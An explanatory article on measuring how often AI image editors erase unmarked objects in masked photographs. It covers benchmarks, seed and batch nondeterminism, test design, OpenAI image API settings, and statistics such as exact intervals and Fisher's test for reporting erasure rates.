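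The gap between GPT-Image-2 and Seedream 5.0 Pro depends on how unfinished tasks are scored. Seedream completed 94% of the tasks within 30 minutes, and Guo and colleagues score the rest as zero. Seedream scored 0.949 on the tasks it completed, but those may be easier than the full set. Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.6-Sol, scored 0.957 with unfinished tasks included. It recreates the picture as code and edits that code, which suits charts and diagrams but would not help with a photograph.

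Yang, Zhang and colleagues report the newest results in *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (October 9, 2026). They tested 58 editing systems on 1,000 tasks that require reasoning, and GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst came first with 56.6% accuracy. That figure combines several requirements, so it does not measure preservation alone. They conclude that recent models already keep a picture's appearance consistent and that the main difficulty is now working out the right edit.

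None of these benchmarks reports how often an unmarked object disappears when the user supplies a mask. Edit-Compass includes marks drawn on the picture but gives a general consistency score. DLEBench uses a judge to look for local errors outside a mask but publishes no separate count of lost objects. VAO-Bench comes closest to a list of objects that must survive, because Guo and colleagues record which content should stay the same in each task, but its editors receive only a picture and a written instruction. Measuring an erasure rate for marked photographs would require such a list, a mask and repeated runs of the same edit.

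## Testing whether an erasure recurs

None of the benchmarks reports an erasure rate for marked photographs, so a user whose kitchen picture has lost its cup has to run the edit again to find out how often this happens. What the user wants to know determines which parts of the test to repeat and which to change.

### Four questions about recurrence

| Question | What changes between runs | What the answer shows |
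|---|---|---|
| Does the same seed lose the cup again? | Nothing | Whether the tester can reproduce the fault on demand |
| Do new seeds lose it? | Only the seed | The erasure rate for this photograph and request |
| Does it happen with other photographs and wordings? | The photograph or the instruction | Whether the fault is general |
| Can another person obtain it? | The tester, account and computer | Whether something in the first user's setup caused it |

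The answers can differ. The editor might erase the cup every time with one seed but keep it with 20 others. The user could then reproduce the fault for a developer whenever necessary, although ordinary users would seldom see it.

Some services don't allow the same-seed test. OpenAI lists no seed among the settings for edit requests, so users of its GPT Image models can't request the same starting noise twice. They can still repeat the edit and measure how often the cup disappears.

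A second person who tries once and gets a picture with the cup has learned very little. If the editor loses the cup in 30% of runs, five runs in a row will all keep it about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The second person also needs the original files and settings. (In the Lightroom case, another user worked from the original poster's photograph.)

### Why a fixed seed may not give the same picture

A seed fixes the starting noise, but not the arithmetic that follows. Graphics processors add up long lists of numbers in groups and round as they go, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a processor kept only three digits:

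$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 \rightarrow 100, \qquad 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) \rightarrow 101$$

On the left, each 0.4 is lost to rounding, while on the right the two 0.4s add up to enough to change the rounded result. The order of addition depends on the type of processor and on the *batch*, the group of requests it handles together. The differences are tiny at first, but they can grow because each denoising step starts from the previous step's result.

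Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, measured the effect in six text-to-image models. They kept the prompt, seed and starting noise the same and compared pictures made alone with pictures made in a batch, usually of eight. An exact repeat of a run, on the same processor and with the same batch, gave a bit-for-bit identical picture. Changing the batch altered almost every picture in most models.

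The table gives the average SSIM between the two versions (1 means identical) for four of the models, using sets of 100 prompts. The bf16 format stores numbers in 16 bits, while int8 and fp8 use 8.

| Model | bf16 | int8 | fp8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.686 |
| FLUX 3 Klein | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.893 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 0.875 | – | 0.863 |
| Emu3.5 | 0.598 | 0.597 | – |

HiDream-O1 produced identical pictures in bf16 and int8, so switching between the two formats doesn't have to change the picture. Emu3.5's pictures, which it builds piece by piece, changed far more than those of the three diffusion models in the table.

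Most of the altered pictures were as good as the originals, except for those with digits. Qwen-Image-2.1 drew a scoreboard correctly when it ran the prompt alone, but not in a batch, where the digits came out wrong or corrupted.

The processor also affects the picture. With Janus-Pro-7B, another model that works piece by piece, switching from one Nvidia card to another changed every picture, by about as much as batching did. With Qwen-Image-2.1, switching cards had less effect than batching.

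Conde and colleagues warn that an editor could preserve the untouched part of a photograph differently for the same reason, but they did not test editors. An editor's output may vary less because the editor can copy from the original photograph. None of these studies showed a cup disappearing because of the batch.

Someone who runs an open model can still generate one picture at a time and record the processor, number format and software versions. If the cup comes back when the tester repeats the seed, the first thing to check is whether any of these conditions changed. Users of a closed service can't see how their requests are batched, and the service might not return the same picture twice even if it accepted a seed.

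### Setting up the test

It is best to write the rules down before the first run:

1. Define the erasure. For the kitchen, the rule might be that no recognisable part of the cup appears anywhere in the raw output. Count a cup that has moved or changed colour separately.
2. Choose the number of runs. Stopping as soon as the cup disappears would make the rate look too high.
3. Leave out the picture that prompted the test. The user noticed it because the cup was missing, so including it would also inflate the rate.
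4. Check the mask for input errors such as reversal, then keep the original photograph, the mask and every raw output.
5. Choose a dated model version, and fix the size, quality, complexity and file format.
6. Save a record of every request, with its time, settings and request number.
7. If the test compares two conditions, alternate between them, so that a change in the service affects both.
8. Hide the condition from whoever judges the pictures.

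Some requests will fail, for example because a safety filter blocks the output or the service is too busy. Failed requests belong in a separate count because they don't show whether the editor would have kept the cup. If one condition has many more failed requests than the other, the remaining pictures may not be comparable.

#### Settings in OpenAI's models

OpenAI lists dated versions of its GPT-Image-2.5 models, such as gpt-image-2.5-sunburst-2026-09-08, but none for GPT-Image-2.6. The name "chatgpt-image-latest" has no date either, so the model behind it could change during a test. Someone testing GPT-Image-2.6 or "chatgpt-image-latest" should finish all the runs within a short time and report when they took place.

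Size and quality both default to "auto", which lets the model choose them to suit the prompt. Two wordings of the same request could then produce pictures of different sizes, and the tester might blame the wording for damage caused by resizing. Setting both explicitly avoids this. On the older gpt-image-1.5, the tester should also keep the input-fidelity setting, which defaults to low, the same in every test.

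The complexity setting may also cause testers to disagree. OpenAI warns that higher levels can introduce unwanted changes, so a tester who leaves the setting at its default, the highest level, could get a different erasure rate from the same photograph than one who sets it to low, and both rates would be right. OpenAI gives no figures for the size of the effect, so it's worth measuring with 20 runs at each level.

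The Responses API automatically rewrites prompts and can add a lot to them. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for a gray tabby cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which could mean that either animal has the scarf. The rewritten prompt puts the scarf on the otter and also asks for a "warm, heartwarming style".

If the Responses API rewrites the prompt differently from run to run, the results can vary because of the wording as well as the noise. Using the Image API avoids that rewriting step. With the Responses API, the tester should save each revised prompt and check whether the runs that lost the cup had different wording. The Image API's response format also has a field for a revised prompt, which is worth saving too.

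OpenAI's Image API can return up to ten pictures from one request. Twenty separate requests make a safer test than two requests of ten, because pictures from the same request could share conditions the user can't see. In its prompting guide for GPT Image 2.5, OpenAI recommends repeating requests to measure consistency and changing one setting at a time, but it doesn't suggest how many repeats to use.

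### How many runs are enough

Suppose every new run has the same chance $p$ of losing the cup, and the result of one run doesn't affect another. The chance of exactly $k$ erasures in $n$ runs is then

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\,p^k\,(1-p)^{n-k}$$

An *exact 95% interval* gives the range of erasure rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. For 6 erasures in 20 runs, the lower limit is the rate at which 6 or more erasures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 6 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

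| Erasures | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 | 100% | 2.5–100% |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 0.1–24.9% |
| 6 in 20 | 30% | 11.9–54.3% |
| 20 in 20 | 100% | 83.2–100% |
| 0 in 20 | 0% | 0–16.8% |
| 0 in 59 | 0% | 0–6.1% |

If a cup goes missing in a single run, the editor's erasure rate could be almost anything. Twenty runs still leave a wide range of possible rates, but they can rule out some claims. For example, 6 erasures in 20 runs would make it unreasonable to call the first one a one-in-a-thousand accident. If the cup survives all 20 runs, the editor could still erase it in about one run in ten.

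For rare faults, the tester can calculate how many runs it takes to have a good chance of seeing at least one:

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If a fault occurs in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 runs is only 64%. With 59 runs, the chance rises to $1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.951$. Reaching a 95% chance takes only 9 runs for a fault that occurs in 30% of runs, but 299 for one that occurs in 1%.

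The table gives an upper limit of 6.1% for 0 in 59, not 5%, because its interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the calculation for 59 runs allows a 5% chance of missing the fault altogether.

All these figures assume that the runs use different noise, so 20 runs with the same seed could count as only one.

### Why 20 runs don't stand for 20 pictures

Two hypothetical editors each edit the same 20 photographs, which all have a cup outside the marked area. One erases the cup in 30% of runs on every photograph, while the other erases it in every run on 6 of the photographs and never on the other 14. If each editor runs once per photograph, both erase about 6 cups. If the second editor runs 20 times on a single photograph, it erases the cup either every time or never, even though its overall rate is 30%.

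Real editors fall between the two. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (Chan and Allen, 2026) ran seven editors ten times on each of 100 marketing and design tasks, many of which told the editor to keep everything else the same. Five people judged each picture without knowing which editor had made it, and the majority decided whether it passed.

Nano Banana Pro passed on 63.8% of single tries. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed about 98% of them within four tries, since $1 - 0.362^4 \approx 0.98$. The estimate from the actual results was 79.9%. For gpt-image-1.5, the rate was 61.2% on the first try and 70.3% within four tries, again below the roughly 98% expected if tasks were equally hard. The editors therefore failed repeatedly on some tasks and rarely on others. Chan and Allen work for Sourceful, whose own editor ranked first in their test, but the clustering appears for all seven editors.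 The test covers every kind of failure, so erasures alone might cluster more or less strongly.

Statisticians describe this clustering with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 when runs on the same picture are no more alike than runs on different pictures, and 1 when the picture decides everything. If a test has $N$ runs in total and $m$ on each picture, it is worth roughly

$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

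independent runs. With $\rho = 0.5$, five runs on each of 20 photographs are worth about $100/3 \approx 33$ independent runs. A hundred runs on one photograph are worth about 2, as evidence about photographs in general.

The same 100 runs on one photograph are still a good measure of that photograph. A user can repeat the edit with new seeds to show that it loses this cup, but needs many photographs, with a count for each, to show that the editor loses cups in general. When Conde and colleagues compared two processors, they likewise based their intervals on their 100 prompts rather than their 272 pairs of pictures.

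### Controls that separate causes

Once the erasure has recurred, the tester can change one part of the request and see whether the erasure happens more or less often. Each changed request needs its own set of runs.

| Control | What to change | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | Leave out the mask but keep the instruction | If the cup now survives, the mask contributed to the loss. If the rate stays similar, the cause probably lies elsewhere |
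| Reversed mask | Swap the editable and protected areas | If the losses stop, the first mask may have been the wrong way round. If nothing changes, the model probably pays little attention to the mask |
| Moved mask | Put a mask of the same size over bare wall, farther from the cup | Fewer losses suggest that the position of the mask matters |
| Reworded instruction | Ask for the same change in different words | A large difference points to the wording |
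| No-change control | Ask for no visible change, or for a barely visible change to the vase | If the cup still disappears, the blue vase isn't needed to cause the loss |
| Cup moved elsewhere | Photograph the kitchen again with the cup in a new place and a jar in its old one | If the cup disappears again, something about the cup matters. If the jar disappears, the place matters |

For the last control, a new photograph works better than the old one with a cup pasted in, because a seam or mismatched shadow could itself lead the model to redraw that spot.

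Running the normal request and each of six controls 20 times produces 140 pictures. Chan and Allen put the cost of a gpt-image-1.5 picture at 17 cents and allow 20 seconds to inspect each one. At those rates, the full set would cost about $24 and take about 47 minutes to check.

Published tests of rewording give mixed results. *Beyond Plausibility* (2026) tried two wordings on 169 requests to move an object, one of which added the distance as a percentage of the picture's size. For both FLUX.2-klein and FLUX.1 Kontext, the average score changed by less than half a point. But *An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) reports that InstructPix2Pix, MagicBrush and two other older editors did markedly worse at removing objects when the wording was more varied. Most other editors showed little decline. These tests measure whether the requested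 edit succeeds, so rewording might affect the unmarked cup differently.

### Comparing two sets of runs

Suppose the cup disappears in 6 of 20 runs with the mask and in 0 of 20 without it. *Fisher's exact test* calculates how surprising that split would be if the mask made no difference. There were 6 erasures among 40 runs, and any 6 of the 40 would then be equally likely to be the ones that lost the cup. The chance that all 6 fall among the runs with the mask is

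$$\frac{\binom{20}{6}}{\binom{40}{6}} = \frac{38{,}760}{3{,}838{,}380} \approx 0.0101$$

All 6 erasures could just as easily have occurred in the runs without a mask, so the two-sided probability, or *p-value*, includes both outcomes and is about 0.02. If the mask had no effect, a split this uneven would occur in about one test in 50. That is fairly good but fragile evidence, because a single erasure among the runs without a mask would raise the p-value to about 0.09.

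Similar counts don't show that two conditions have the same erasure rate. Suppose leaving out the mask lowers the true rate from 30% to 5%. With 20 runs per condition, Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.05 only about 45% of the time, so the tester would miss this large improvement more often than not.

Trying many variants makes it more likely that one will seem to have an effect by chance. If none of six controls has any effect, but each has a 5% chance of appearing to have one, the chance that at least one appears to is about 26% ($1-0.95^6$). This figure is rough because the controls share the same baseline runs. One solution is to choose the most important comparison before starting. Another is to divide the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.008 for six, so the result of 0.02 would not be enough.

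The most convincing check is to repeat the interesting comparison with new pictures. If the cup disappears in 12 of 40 new runs with the mask and in none of 40 without it, the p-value is about 0.0002.

This also applies to users who keep changing the instruction until the cup stays. At an erasure rate of 30%, a change of wording that has no effect will still appear to fix the problem on the first try 70% of the time.

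When an open model accepts seeds, the tester can use the same 20 seeds in both conditions and compare the results seed by seed. Seeds that give the same result both times don't help distinguish the conditions. If the cup disappears only with the mask for 6 seeds, and only without the mask for none, the p-value is $2 \times 0.5^6 \approx 0.03$. Fisher's test doesn't suit this comparison because it treats all 40 runs as independent.

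### Published tests of repeatability

Several papers repeat their experiments with new seeds, mostly to show that one method really scores better than another. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed of these tests in October, in *One Evaluation Is Enough*. They ran their editor, which uses SD-Turbo (a fast relative of Stable Diffusion) and makes each edit in one main step, on every PIE-Bench case with 11 seeds.

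| Measure of the background | Average and standard deviation over 11 seeds | Worst seed | Default seed (42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR, higher is better | 23.583 ± 0.084 dB | 23.428 dB | 23.740 dB |
| SSIM, higher is better | 0.779 ± 0.001 | 0.778 | 0.781 |
| LPIPS, lower is better | 0.112 ± 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.109 |

The average barely changes from seed to seed. Even the worst seed scored better than the rival method, ChordEdit, which averaged 22.63 dB, so that comparison doesn't depend on a lucky seed. But the paper's headline figures are slightly better than a typical seed would give, because they come from seed 42, which did best of the 11 on all four measures of preservation (the fourth is the average squared error).

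A stable average is weak evidence that the result for any one picture is stable. PIE-Bench has 700 cases, and averaging 700 independent results reduces the random variation by a factor of $\sqrt{700} \approx 26$. A standard deviation of 0.084 dB in the average could therefore come from single-picture results that vary by about 2 dB from seed to seed.

The kitchen example shows how many erasures could go unnoticed in such an average. A PSNR of 23.58 dB corresponds to a mean squared error of about 285. If the editor also erases the cup, the error rises to about 320 and the PSNR for that picture falls by about 0.5 dB. If every picture in the test were like the kitchen and the editor erased the cup in 5% of them, the average PSNR would fall by 0.025 dB, less than a third of the standard deviation between seeds. The editor would have to erase the cup in about one picture in six to lower the average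 by a full standard deviation.

Other repeated tests follow the same pattern:

- *MPIE-Bench* (2026), a test of edits to pictures of several people, ran three open editors with three seeds on 150 samples. The averages had standard deviations of around 0.01, but the paper notes that variation between runs of a single picture was larger.
- *Beyond Plausibility* used four seeds on the same 94 cases. FireRed-Edit scored between 22.2 and 24.1, and FLUX.2-dev between 16.5 and 19.8.
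- *PROPS* (2026), which tests whether generators keep the current look of an object, used three seeds. The standard deviation for FLUX.3-klein was 1.4 points around an average of 30.0.
- *DecFlowEdit* (2026) repeated its main PIE-Bench experiments with five seeds and found that its gains in background preservation were large compared with the variation between runs.
- *ChordEdit* (2026) shows how its scores are distributed over 20 seeds and describes the method as robust to the choice of seed.

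These results are good evidence about rankings, but none gives the share of runs in which a named object disappears from a particular picture. Chan and Allen's test comes closer because it records a pass or failure for every run, but a failure could mean a missing cup, a misspelled label or no edit at all. To report an erasure rate, researchers would need to publish the number of runs in which each object disappeared from each picture, along with the average.

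### Reporting the result

A short report needs these items:

- The editor's name and dated version, the service or computer, and the dates of the runs
- The original photograph, the mask and all raw outputs
- The exact instruction, any revised prompts, and the size, quality, complexity and seeds where the editor has them
- The rule for counting an erasure, and who applied it
- The number of erasures and runs, the exact 95% interval, and the number of failed requests
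- Every control and variant, with its count, including those that made no difference
- Scores for other changes outside the marked area
- The result of any attempt by another person

For the kitchen example, the main result might read: "The cup was missing in 6 of 20 runs (30%, exact 95% confidence interval 11.9–54.3%), and no requests failed."

The table gives the strongest conclusion each pattern of results supports. It applies only if the counts come from raw outputs, because a composite would hide the loss.

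| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1 erasure in 1 run, no repeats | The editor can lose the cup. The rate is unknown |
| The same seed loses it again, but 20 new seeds keep it | The tester can reproduce the fault, but it probably affects fewer than 17% of new runs |
| The same seed keeps it on the second try | The batch, processor, software or model version may have changed. This doesn't show that the fault has gone |
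| 6 erasures in 20 runs with new seeds | The fault recurs for this photograph and request, probably in 12–54% of runs |
| 0 erasures in 20 runs with new seeds | The rate is probably below 17%. The first loss may have been a rare event, or the service may have changed since |
| Frequent losses on one photograph, almost none on many others | Something about that photograph or its mask matters. The result doesn't describe the editor in general |
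| Losses across many photographs and wordings | This version of the editor has a general weakness |
| 6 in 20 with the mask, 0 in 20 without | The mask probably contributes, if the tester planned this comparison in advance. New runs should confirm it |
| Similar rates in every control | The test has not found the cause. Differences too small for 20 runs to show may remain |
| One tester gets 6 in 20 and another gets 0 in 20 with the same files and settings | Something in the two setups probably differs. The request records are the place to look for it |
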